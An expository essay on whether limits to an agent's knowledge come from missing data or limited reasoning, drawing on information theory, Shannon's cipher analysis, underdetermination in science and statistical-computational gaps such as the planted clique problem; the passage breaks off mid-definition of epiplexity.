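# Missing Data or Limited Intelligence: What Bounds What an Agent Can Learn About the World

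## The question, and how to tell the two limits apart

People fail to understand or predict things either because their data do not contain the answer or because nobody has worked it out from the data. An *informational limit* is uncertainty that remains however well an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) reasons from its data. A *cognitive limit* is uncertainty that better reasoning from the same data would remove. Statisticians, information theorists and philosophers have all drawn versions of this distinction. It matters most when asking what a far more capable reasoner could learn from the evidence people already have, because greater intelligence reduces only cognitive limits.

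Here are three things that nobody knows. The first is the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi. The longest calculation so far reached 314 trillion digits in November 2025 after 110 days of computing, according to Yee's home page for *y-cruncher*, the program that ran it. The definition of pi fixes every digit, so finding this one takes only computation and no new data.

No one knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. The Roman biographer Suetonius wrote in *Julius Caesar II. XLV-LIII* that Caesar's baldness troubled him and that he combed his thin hair forward from the crown, so 100,000, an ordinary figure for a full head, is probably too high. We have little evidence beyond that. The philosopher Stephen Mumford gives a similar example in *An Unknowable Truth* (2014). Either a dinosaur sneezed on this exact spot 100 million years ago or none did, and we have no way of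 finding out which.

The last is the moment at which a particular atom of carbon-14 will decay. Its half-life is about 5,700 years, so the odds are even that it will go within that time. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics nothing in or around the atom today fixes the moment, and a physicist with perfect instruments could only quote the odds. (Some rival interpretations do posit hidden facts that fix it, but they generally also imply that nobody can get at those facts in advance.)

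We can tell these cases apart by asking whether unlimited thinking would end the agent's ignorance, or whether it would need to observe more. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a computer whose program you know. If the program's input depends on a coin toss you did not see, no amount of thinking will tell you its output. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, you can work out the output by thinking alone. By this test, the limit is cognitive for the digit of pi and informational for Caesar's hairs, which a patient observer in 44 BC could have counted. It is also informational for the atom's decay, but there the only observation that would help is seeing the decay happen.

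A cognitive limit is *computational* if working out the answer takes too much time or memory, as with pi, and *conceptual* if a mind cannot form an idea that the answer requires, as a cat presumably cannot form the idea of a prime number. Philosophers call the conceptual kind cognitive closure. The test therefore needs an imagined agent, the *unbounded reasoner*, which has the same data as the real agent but no limit on computation or on the hypotheses it can consider.

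### Putting numbers on ignorance

*Data* are whatever an agent has observed. A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of how things stand, and a *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees the data in question. Bayes' rule turns the prior into new probabilities once the data arrive:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the data.

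Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), gives an example with three urns, A, B and C, one of which contains only black balls and the others only white. With no reason to favor any urn, the prior probability that C is the black one is 1/3. Someone then opens A and finds white balls. This was certain to happen if C is the black urn, and it had a probability of 2/3 overall, so the new probability for C is (1 × 1/3) / (2/3), or 1/2. If B also turns out to contain white balls, the probability rises to 1.

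The *bit* is the unit of uncertainty, equal to the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The *entropy* of a question Q, written H(Q), is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible answers, where p is the probability of each. The question of which urn is black has an entropy of 1.585 bits, and a decimal digit with ten equally likely values has 3.32. Opening urn A leaves no uncertainty if the balls are black, which happens a third of the time, and 1 bit if they are white. The average uncertainty left over, 0.667 bits, is the *conditional entropy*, H(Q|D). *Mutual information* is the entropy minus the conditional entropy, here 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. It is the average amount by which opening A reduces your uncertainty about which urn is black.

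One more tool is needed, a way to score an agent's probabilities. Under *log loss* an agent that gave probability a to the answer that turned out right pays log₂(1/a) bits, so 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains, this is essentially the only score with two attractive properties together. It rewards agents for stating their honest probabilities, and it depends only on what they said about the thing that happened, ignoring what they said about things that did not. (For questions with just two answers other scores manage both.)

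### Splitting the loss

Write p* for the best possible probabilities given the data, those of the unbounded reasoner, and a for the agent's own. Then

expected log loss = H(Q|D) + average divergence of a from p*

To prove this, we split the agent's loss, log₂(1/a), into the sum of log₂(1/p*) and log₂(p*/a). The average of log₂(1/p*) over cases is, by definition, the conditional entropy H(Q|D), which is the informational part of the loss. The average of log₂(p*/a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cognitive part. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent's probabilities match the best ones.

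Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, sets out the proof that the most any method can gain by using the data, compared with ignoring them, is the mutual information I(Q;D), however complex the method is and however much computing power it uses. This limit can be very low. For example, suppose a quantity's departure from its average each day is three-tenths of the previous day's departure plus fresh random noise. By Catt's figures, a perfect forecaster using the past gains about 0.07 bits one day ahead and less than 0.01 bits two days ahead, so it would be hard to tell apart from a forecaster who only quotes the long-run odds. Catt presents the underlying mathematics as standard and credits the mutual information result to DelSole's 2004 work on climate predictability.

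Social scientists more often predict a number and measure the squared error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use the corresponding split. Group together all the people who look identical in the data. An algorithm has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, and the best choice is the group's average outcome. Then

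expected squared error = average spread of outcomes within groups + average squared gap between the prediction and the group's true average

The spread within groups is the *irreducible error*, which changes only if the outcome or the features used to predict it change. The squared gap is the *learning error*.

In this invented example, both parts are above zero. A machine displays a card with a whole number and then lights a lamp. The lamp is red 90% of the time if the number is prime, and green 90% of the time if it is not. Half the cards show primes. An agent knows all this, sees the card 8,051, and has one second to give a probability for green. The number is 83 × 97, so the best possible answer is 90%. An agent that cannot factor it in time can do no better than 50%. Another agent factors it correctly but forgets how often the lamp shows the less likely color, and answers 99%.

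| Agent | Probability for green | Expected log loss (bits) | Informational part | Cognitive part | Squared error: irreducible + learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded reasoner | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.09 + 0 |
| Cannot factor in time | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.09 + 0.16 |
| Factors, then overconfident | 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 | 0.09 + 0.008 |

Only looking inside the faulty mechanism could reduce the 0.469 bits. Each limit's share of the loss depends on the scoring rule, since poor reasoning accounts for 53% of the hurried agent's log loss and 64% of its squared error. But the same parts are zero under both rules. The calculation also doesn't distinguish computational limits from conceptual ones. An agent with no concept of a prime number would also assign a probability of 50% and lose the same 0.531 bits, but another hour to think would not help it.

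The digits of pi are an extreme case. The unbounded reasoner knows every digit, so H(Q|D) is zero, and an agent that gives each digit 10% loses 3.32 bits per digit, all of it cognitive. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require you to be at least as sure of the second. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Standard probability theory therefore describes only the unbounded reasoner. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, quotes the statistician Savage's complaint that the theory would require someone betting on a remote digit to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Real agents are often right to leave such a digit unknown. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023)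 reports no known result on whether one can predict the nth digit better than chance in a time that grows more slowly than n.

We knew the floor of 0.469 bits in the lamp example because we knew the rule, but outside invented examples the floor is usually unknown. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the point in a technical setting. Test results are enough to estimate an agent's loss and to rank one agent above another, but estimating how far an agent is from the best possible predictor requires a separate estimate of how well that predictor would do. You therefore can't tell from a bad score alone which of the two limits an agent has reached.

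### What the split depends on

The line between the two limits depends on the prior and on what counts as data. The calculation above takes one prior as given, but two unbounded reasoners with different priors can reach different probabilities from the same evidence. Solomonoff induction, which favors hypotheses that a short computer program can express, is the best-known attempt at a general-purpose prior. If a prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can correct it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. An agent that cannot conceive of the true hypothesis is in much the same position, so the unbounded reasoner must have no limits on its hypotheses or its computing.

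*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that the "irreducible" part of a loss is irreducible only relative to the data one observes. Background knowledge counts as part of that data. If the card is the only datum and nobody has told the agent how the lamp works, even the unbounded reasoner can factor 8,051 and still learn nothing about the lamp. An expert who reads an X-ray better than a layman may be more skilled, but also has stored data from thousands of earlier X-rays, so a fair comparison of two minds has to count what each has already seen.

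The same question complicates learning error. Lundberg and colleagues say that having too few past cases to learn from raises learning error and does not affect irreducible error. But an agent with forty examples may misjudge a group's average because of bad luck in the sample, and no amount of thought would correct that. By the think-more or see-more test, that part of the error is informational. The solution is to count the past cases as part of the data and compare the agent with the best predictions anyone could derive from all of it. *From Predictions to Decisions* uses this baseline. Learning error is then the extra error from using the data less well than possible.

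All these scores measure prediction, which is not the same as explanation or understanding. Laplace gives the example of the comet that Halley recognized in the records of 1531, 1607 and 1682. Anyone with those three dates and no physics could have guessed that it would return some 75 years after the last. Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the orbit, and predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759, about three weeks later than it did. His calculation improved the forecast and also explained why the intervals were unequal, but log loss measures only the forecast.

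A more extreme case comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof too long or tangled for any person to follow. People can then be certain that the theorem is true without understanding why.

The unbounded reasoner might not understand more than we do in every sense. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. Patterns of cells form, travel and collide like objects. An observer with unlimited computing can simulate the grid cell by cell and does not need to notice the objects, but a limited observer has to learn what kinds there are and how they behave. Some of what people call understanding may therefore be a response to cognitive limits. For this reason, the cognitive part of a loss should cover only what better reasoning would add to prediction, and claims about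 explanation need a separate argument.

### Laplace's intelligence

Laplace had noticed both sources of disagreement. He wrote that people hold different opinions largely because they have different data, but that in complicated questions two people can also reach different results from the same data. His book contains the best-known picture of a mind that has neither problem. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew at one instant all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyze these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or in the past.

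Complete data and unlimited thought are separate conditions. A person with complete data and an ordinary brain would have a record of every molecule in the atmosphere but still couldn't work out whether it will rain. The unbounded reasoner has unlimited thought but only ordinary data. Both parts of the loss fall to zero for every possible question only when an agent has both complete data and unlimited thought.

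Even that requires a further assumption, which Laplace made openly, that every event follows necessarily from what came before. He held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the two seem different only because of our ignorance. But if standard quantum mechanics is right, even complete knowledge of the present is not enough to predict when the carbon-14 atom will decay, so H(Q|D) stays above zero for Laplace's intelligence too. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that a mind with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, but still bound by physical law, would have some uncertainty at the atomic scale, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids exact knowledge of a particle's position and momentum together. The paper adds that chaos can amplify this uncertainty until it affects things people care about.

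Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described, and that astronomy gave only a feeble idea of it. The unbounded reasoner is closer to us because it has only the data people actually have. It would know the quadrillionth digit of pi, but to work out what Caesar's hair was like, it would have to start from Suetonius.

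## Questions that the data leave open

No amount of thinking about Suetonius's remarks will produce a count of Caesar's hairs. The reason is the *data processing inequality*, a theorem by which nothing you work out from some data can tell you more about their source than the data do. Write V for the unknown thing, Y for the data and V̂ for whatever an agent concludes from Y. Then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

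The lamp from the last section is usually red for prime numbers and green for the rest. If you can see the lamp but not the card, looking at it reduces your uncertainty about whether the number is prime from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so you gain 0.531 bits of information. If a friend looks at the lamp for you and misreports its color 10% of the time, you gain only 0.320 bits. Your friend can lose some of the 0.531 bits but cannot add to them, and the same is true of any analyst who knows only the color, however intelligent.

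An agent draws its conclusion from the data alone, so the conclusion adds no information about V for someone who already has the data. The data and the conclusion together therefore carry exactly I(V; Y) bits about V, and the conclusion alone can't carry more than that.

This rule also holds for software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a license plate. The software can produce readable characters because it learned from thousands of other photographs what plates look like. Those photographs count as part of its data, but they contain nothing about this particular plate. If the blur has made an 8 and a B look exactly alike, the software can only choose whichever is more common on plates.

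*Fano's inequality* turns a shortage of bits into an error rate. If V has M equally likely values, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(V; Y) + 1) / log₂ M

Here log₂ M is the agent's initial uncertainty and I(V; Y) is the information the data supply. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, errors can be rare only if I(V; Y) is close to log₂ M. The basic form of the theorem uses the information in the agent's conclusion. The data processing inequality lets us replace this with the information in the data, so the lower bound on error holds for every method.

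Suppose a detective has 1,048,576 equally likely suspects, which is 20 bits of uncertainty, and the evidence supplies 10 bits on average. The detective will name the wrong person at least 1 − 11/20, or 45%, of the time. The actual error rate can be much higher, depending on how the information is spread across cases. If half of all cases have a witness who names the culprit and the other half have no evidence, the average is 10 bits and the best possible detective is wrong in almost exactly half of all cases. But if the evidence in every case answers ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, 1,024 suspects always remain and the best possible detective is wrong 99.9% of the time.

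For a question with only two answers, this formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, because its right-hand side is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher give a sharper version that works for this case. It shows that anyone relying on the lamp's 0.531 bits will be wrong at least 10% of the time about whether the card shows a prime. Simply trusting the lamp gives an error rate of exactly 10%.

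The floor is also lower for a rough answer, so data that can't settle an exact question may still settle a coarser one. If the suspects live in 1,024 districts of 1,024 people each, identifying the right district takes only 10 bits, so ten well-chosen questions could be enough.

### How much text a cipher needs

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked how safe a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, which is to say an unbounded reasoner. He worked out how much data such an enemy would need to break the cipher.

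In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements, and there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. If all are equally likely, the key has an entropy of 88.4 bits.

What gives the key away is that English has patterns. A letter picked at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits, but in English the letters before it help you guess it (a *u* nearly always follows a *q*), and a common estimate is that each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of the language. It means that only about one string in 2^(3.2N) of all those N letters long reads as English. An enemy who tries every key on a message of N letters should therefore find about

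2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

wrong keys that happen to produce English. This number falls below 1 when N passes 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. At 40 letters the chance of even one false reading is about one in 800 billion. Shannon called the crossing point the *unicity distance*:

unicity distance = entropy of the key / redundancy per letter

Shannon's own numbers were different. He put the redundancy at 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.3 bits, and his introduction gives a unicity distance of about 30 letters. But he took the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be 20, when it is about 27. With the correct value, the formula gives 38 letters. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie corrects the same error in Shannon's 1945 memorandum, in a preface on the website of the IACR, the international association of cryptologists.

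Later in the paper, Shannon made a better estimate. A short message does not use the whole alphabet, so it depends on only part of the key, and some patterns of English show only in longer texts. After allowing for both, he got 27 letters, and he reported from experience that the true figure was between 20 and 30. With 30 letters there is nearly always one solution, and with 20 it is usually easy to find several. With 8 letters, about an eighth of all reasonable English strings of that length would fit. The simple formula's 28 is probably right partly by luck, since it counts the whole key and those longer-text patterns.

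We can follow the uncertainty as it shrinks in an easier cipher. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has just 26 keys. Shannon put a pencil down at random in a book and hit the middle of the word "increases", so that his message began with the letters *creas*. He then used tables of English letter frequencies to calculate how probable each of the 26 readings was as more letters came in. These are the four that did best after three letters:

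| Letters intercepted | *creas* | *pernf* | *lanjb* | *tivrj* | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4.70 |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 3% | 11% | 4.13 |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 13% | 28% | 3.22 |
| 3 | 11% | 44% | 25% | 17% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

After four letters, the most likely candidate is *pern*, as in "supernatural", but it is wrong. An analyst who reasoned perfectly from these frequencies would have chosen it until the fifth letter arrived.

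Shannon used the unicity distance to judge claims that someone had solved a cipher. If the text is much longer than the unicity distance, the solution is trustworthy, and if it is about as long or shorter, the solution is "highly suspicious". He was thinking of cases like the messages that some readers thought Francis Bacon had hidden in Shakespeare's plays. An analyst who doesn't know the type of cipher has to count it as part of the key, which raises the unicity distance, and an analyst who invents a new system for each message can find almost anything in it.

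The Zodiac Killer, who murdered at least five people in California in the late 1960s, sent newspapers two ciphers that fall on opposite sides of this line. One has 340 symbols, and David Oranchak, Jarl Van Eycke and Sam Blake solved it in December 2020, after 51 years. In *Unicity distance of the Zodiac-340 cipher* (2021), von zur Gathen calculated that a cipher of this type needs at most 152 symbols to determine the reading. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) concludes that, on von zur Gathen's assumptions, the 2020 solution is the only plausible reading.

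The other cipher follows the words "My name is" and has only 13 characters. The blog Cipher Mysteries (2017) mentions two name-like phrases that people have fitted to it, "Laura Catapult" and "Gary Lyle Large". According to the television network A&E, an amateur investigator named Alex Baber claims to have found the killer's name in it with the help of AI. Thirteen characters are too few for any solver, human or machine, to prove whose name it is from the cipher alone. They can still rule out many names, so the cipher might help to pick out one suspect if other evidence narrowed the list to a handful.

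AI can solve difficult ciphers when the text is long enough. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, a wartime message written on Napoleon's orders in 1809 that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. The limit in that case was cognitive, as it is for modern ciphers whose text determines the answer but which would take far too long to break.

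### The one-time pad

An enemy cannot break some ciphers, however much text they intercept. In a one-time pad, which Shannon called the Vernam system, the sender shifts each letter by its own random amount and never uses the list of shifts again. Suppose an enemy intercepts KQXBT. If the shifts were 18, 23, 23, 14 and 16, the message is STAND. If they were 25, 12, 23, 6 and 15, it is LEAVE. Every string of five letters has exactly one set of shifts that turns it into KQXBT, and all the sets are equally likely.

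Whatever the message M, the pad has a 1 in 26⁵ chance of turning it into this particular text E. P(E | M) is therefore the same for every M and equal to P(E), so Bayes' rule multiplies each message's prior probability by 1. An enemy who thought an order to leave was 70% likely before the interception should still think so after it. The mutual information between text and message is zero, so by the data processing inequality no analysis of the text can reveal anything about the message except its length.

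Shannon proved that this protection requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message, so a long message needs a long key, which has to reach the receiver in secret. The key must also be truly random. If the sender takes the shifts from the text of a book, both the key and the message have patterns, and Shannon notes that analysts can usually find a unique solution.

Even a short key can be safe if the message has no patterns. Suppose a simple substitution cipher is used on a language in which all letters are equally likely and independent of each other. Any amount of ciphertext, even a million letters, would leave all 26! keys exactly as probable as before, because the ciphertext is equally likely under every key.

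### Rival theories that fit the same facts

Hypotheses that predict the same data, as those 26! keys do, are *observationally equivalent*. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If both give the data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds stay where the prior put them. Philosophers discuss this problem in science as the *underdetermination of theory by evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopping trip. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, I know you did not buy six oranges, but you may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two and six. A look in your bag would settle it. (A correlation can likewise fit several stories about what causes what, and experiments can often separate them.)

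The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from it, they have to add other assumptions, for example about how their instruments work, and when the prediction fails they know only that something in the group is wrong. Newton's followers had derived from the theory that light consists of particles that it travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's apparatus showed the opposite. Duhem argued that the mistake might lie in one of their other assumptions, and that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the result if they had cared to.

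Astronomers have met this problem in practice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and supposed that there was an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury and looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. Both puzzles were eventually solved. The one about Mercury was partly cognitive, because astronomers had the observations for decades before anyone thought of the theory that explains them.

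W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem. He held that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web, and that we could keep any one of them "come what may" by changing enough of the others. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street could look at a row of wooden ones and decide it was a hallucination. Quine did not think this reasonable. He thought we choose among the theories that observation and logic allow by preferring simple theories and small changes to our beliefs. In Bayesian terms, these preferences are part of the prior, which makes the hallucination very improbable without ruling it out. Quine's argument shows that the evidence alone doesn't force a conclusion on us, but the theories that survive the evidence can still differ in probability.

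Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave the best-known reply in 1991. The predictions we can derive from a theory depend on auxiliary knowledge, which changes, and new instruments change what we can observe. Two theories that nobody can tell apart today may therefore make different testable predictions later, as the particle and wave theories of light did once Foucault could compare the speed of light in air and in water. Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with all the same consequences may not be equally well supported, because one may follow from a broader theory that has its own evidence.

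Defenders of underdetermination answer that a theory may always have some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. Philip Kitcher and many others want to see the rival before they worry about it. I think Laudan and Leplin's argument defeats the idea that theories that fit the data equally well now must always do so, but it can't show that no such tie is permanent. Bas van Fraassen's example of a permanent tie comes from Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. If Newton's laws are true, no future instrument could reveal that velocity, because the laws apply to the instrument too.

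It is less clear whether anyone is then ignorant of anything. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) discuss the response that two such rivals are one theory in two wordings, and suggest reading some of Einstein's arguments for relativity this way. If there is no fact about the speed of the whole universe, no data about it are missing. That response works less well for John Earman's example. General relativity allows universes that differ in overall shape but that no observer inside could tell apart, even one who lived forever. The shape of space looks like a real fact, and if we live in one of those universes, nobody in it will ever have the evidence to determine its shape.

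### Why data are missing, and for how long

All these limits hold for a fixed set of data. More data could remove them, but whether anyone can get more depends on why the data are missing.

Often a question is open because nobody has collected the data. Most of the ocean floor has no detailed sonar map, although ships can make one. The hairs on Caesar's head could also have been counted while he was alive, but if no trace of the number survives, it can no longer be learned.

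Data can also be too coarse. A kitchen scale that displays whole grams shows zero for a single grain of rice, and studying that zero won't reveal the grain's weight. If we weigh a thousand grains together, the scale may show 21 grams, which makes the average grain about 0.021 grams. To find the weight of the first grain, we would still need a finer scale. We can overcome this kind of coarseness only while we can still go back and measure the thing again. We can't do that with a low-resolution photograph of a face in a crowd, because the moment has passed.

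Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of noise, meaning random disturbance in each reading. Suppose the quantity you want typically varies by a tenth as much as the noise does, and that both follow a bell curve. One reading then gives you about 0.007 bits of information about the quantity. A hundred independent readings of the same fixed quantity give 0.5 bits, and ten thousand give 3.3. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Repetition doesn't remove an error that is the same in every reading, such as a badly set zero, so you need a different instrument to correct it. If the event happened once and a noisy recording is all that is left of it, the noise permanently limits what you can learn.

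Some data do not exist yet, such as next week's lottery numbers. Waiting will supply them, but too late for a forecast. Other future events can be predicted from data we already have. Astronomers can calculate the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, for example. An informational limit therefore applies to a future event only to the extent that the data available now do not determine it.

The last group of limits comes from physical law. One is the limit on predicting when the carbon-14 atom will decay. Physicists have tested whether particles carry hidden instructions that determine what they will do. In pairs of entangled particles, the measured results were correlated in ways that such instructions could not produce, unless something travels faster than light between the particles or the choice of what to measure was not independent of the particles' state. The limit on forecasting the decay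 is therefore permanent if the standard reading of quantum mechanics is right.

Quantum mechanics limits knowledge of the present too. A photon can be polarized at any angle, and writing the angle down exactly would take infinitely many digits. But Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring a single photon yields at most one bit of information about that angle. Repeating a measurement usually reduces noise, but measuring a photon generally disturbs it, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown state to be copied. An observer can measure the angle to any desired precision only with a source of identically prepared photons, by measuring enough of them.

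Distance sets the other physical limit. No light has yet reached us from regions that are now more than about 46 billion light-years away. We can guess that they resemble our own surroundings, but we have no observations of them. Light from some of them will arrive eventually. But if the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, light that leaves a galaxy today from more than about 17 billion light-years away will never reach us. We can see many such galaxies as they were long ago, because that light set out when they were much closer. We would never see what is happening in them now, although an astronomer living there could.

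## Answers that are in the data but cost too much to compute

A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the unicity distance, roughly the length of ciphertext needed to determine the key, is 128/3.2, or 40 letters. One intercepted sentence can therefore be enough. But a computer trying a billion billion keys per second would take about 10 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Nobody has published a shortcut that would make the search feasible for a well-designed modern cipher.

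This limit is computational because the enemy has the data and knows how to use them, but the computation takes too long. H(Q|D) is close to zero because an unbounded reasoner could read the message as soon as the ciphertext arrived. A real enemy with the same ciphertext is still about as unsure of the key as before receiving it.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call a reasoner *logically omniscient* if it knows every consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner would know from the rules of chess alone whether White can force a win. Standard probability theory assumes this ideal, so a perfect Bayesian can't be unsure about a digit of pi.

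If you know that the market closes when it rains, and you know that it is raining, you can be expected to know that the market is closed. But repeating such deductions without limit leads from the axioms of arithmetic to every theorem that follows from them. Each step takes real agents time, and they also have to choose which steps to take, because most consequences of what they know are useless to them. In a chess game with 30 legal moves at every turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining about 600 trillion lines of play.

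How much this limits an agent depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. With n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. A computer a thousand times faster would let the first method handle inputs ten times as large in the same time, but would let the second handle only about ten more items.

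### A hidden group in a network

The *planted clique problem* shows how far apart the limits set by data and by computation can be. To build the network, someone tosses a coin for each pair of n points to decide whether to link them, then picks k of the points at random and adds any missing links between them. These k points now form a clique, meaning that each is linked to all the others. A solver who sees only the finished network has to identify the k points.

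The data can answer this only if the planted clique stands out from those that arise by luck. A given set of k points contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it forms a clique by luck with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). There are fewer than nᵏ such sets. The logarithm, in base 2, of the expected number of lucky cliques is therefore roughly

k log₂ n − k²/2

which reaches zero at k = 2 log₂ n. For a million points this is about 40. The estimate is a little high, since the exact formula predicts about 130 lucky cliques of 33 points in such a network and almost certainly none of 34. A planted clique of 40 would be the only one of its size, with less than one chance in 10,000 that some outsider could replace a member without breaking it.

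Well below 2 log₂ n, no method can succeed, however long it runs. (Strictly, as Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, notes, the known proof covers the task of telling whether a network has a planted clique at all. Researchers expect the same threshold for naming its members.)

Nobody can find the 40 points by checking every set of 40, because a million points contain about 10¹⁹² such sets. Counting each point's links is quicker. An ordinary point in this network has about 500,000 links, give or take 500. Each member of a planted clique of 10,000 has about 5,000 more, ten times the usual spread, so you can find the clique by picking the points with the most links. In a clique of 1,000, members gain only about 500 links, and some 160,000 ordinary points have at least that many extra by chance.

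Better methods combine these small excesses across the whole network. In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov did this using the eigenvectors of the table of which points are linked. Their method works when k is at least a fixed multiple of √n. A clique of 40 is far too small for it, because each member gains about 20 links.

Leaving aside the constant multiples, the problem has three regimes:

| Points in the network | Impossible: clique smaller than about | Hard: possible, but no fast method known | Easy: clique larger than about |
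|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 to 32 | 32 |
| 1 million | 40 | 40 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 80 to 1 million | 1 million |

Guessing some members first can reveal a group smaller than the square root of the number of points, but it takes far too many tries. If you knew ten of the 40 members, only about 1,000 outsiders would have links to all ten, and the other 30 members would be hidden among them. Since 30 is close to the square root of 1,000, a fast method could probably find them. But the chance that ten random points are all members is about 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁴. Even a search that tried only groups of ten with links to each other would need about 10³¹ tries.

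If the clique's size is a fixed fraction of √n, the number of members you have to guess is also fixed, so the running time is polynomial, although the power of n may be high. For cliques near 2 log₂ n, the number of members you have to guess grows with the network, and the running time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The gap remained in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reported that decades of effort had produced no polynomial-time method for cliques much smaller than √n. The paper gives a method that finds cliques of 0.33√n in about the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The best previous very fast method needed cliques of about 0.61√n. In October, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studied networks with several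 planted cliques and still relied on a conjecture for its claims about which cases are hard.

Statisticians have found apparent gaps of this kind in more practical problems, such as dividing a social network into communities. Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018), in *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps*, describe them with two thresholds for the strength of the signal. No method works below the lower threshold, and between the two some method works but no fast one does. More samples can strengthen the signal, so an analyst between the thresholds can sometimes solve the problem by collecting more data than a reasoner with unlimited computation would need. The limit is still cognitive, because the original data already contained the answer and more computation would have found it.

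### Random to one observer and not to another

Shannon proved that a one-time pad needs a key at least as uncertain as the message. In practice, people often start from a short key and use a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that expands a random seed into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. A reasoner with unlimited computing power who knows the program is uncertain about only 128 bits. But if the generator is good, no polynomial-time test can tell its output from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

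An enemy who intercepts a short message may be unable to tell whether the sender used a true one-time pad or a pseudorandom generator. With the pad, the enemy lacks the information needed to read the message, whereas with a generator the information is there, at least if the message is long enough to determine the seed, but recovering it takes too much computation. A generator can be built by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The software library JAX makes its random numbers this way, as Finzi and colleagues point out.

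Finzi and colleagues want to measure what an observer with limited computing can learn from data, and they call their measure *epiplexity*. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data and run within a time limit T. A good program may be long, because it has to describe the patterns in the data, but it leaves less of the data unexplained. For each program P, add its length in bits to its expected log loss on the data X:

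total description = length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

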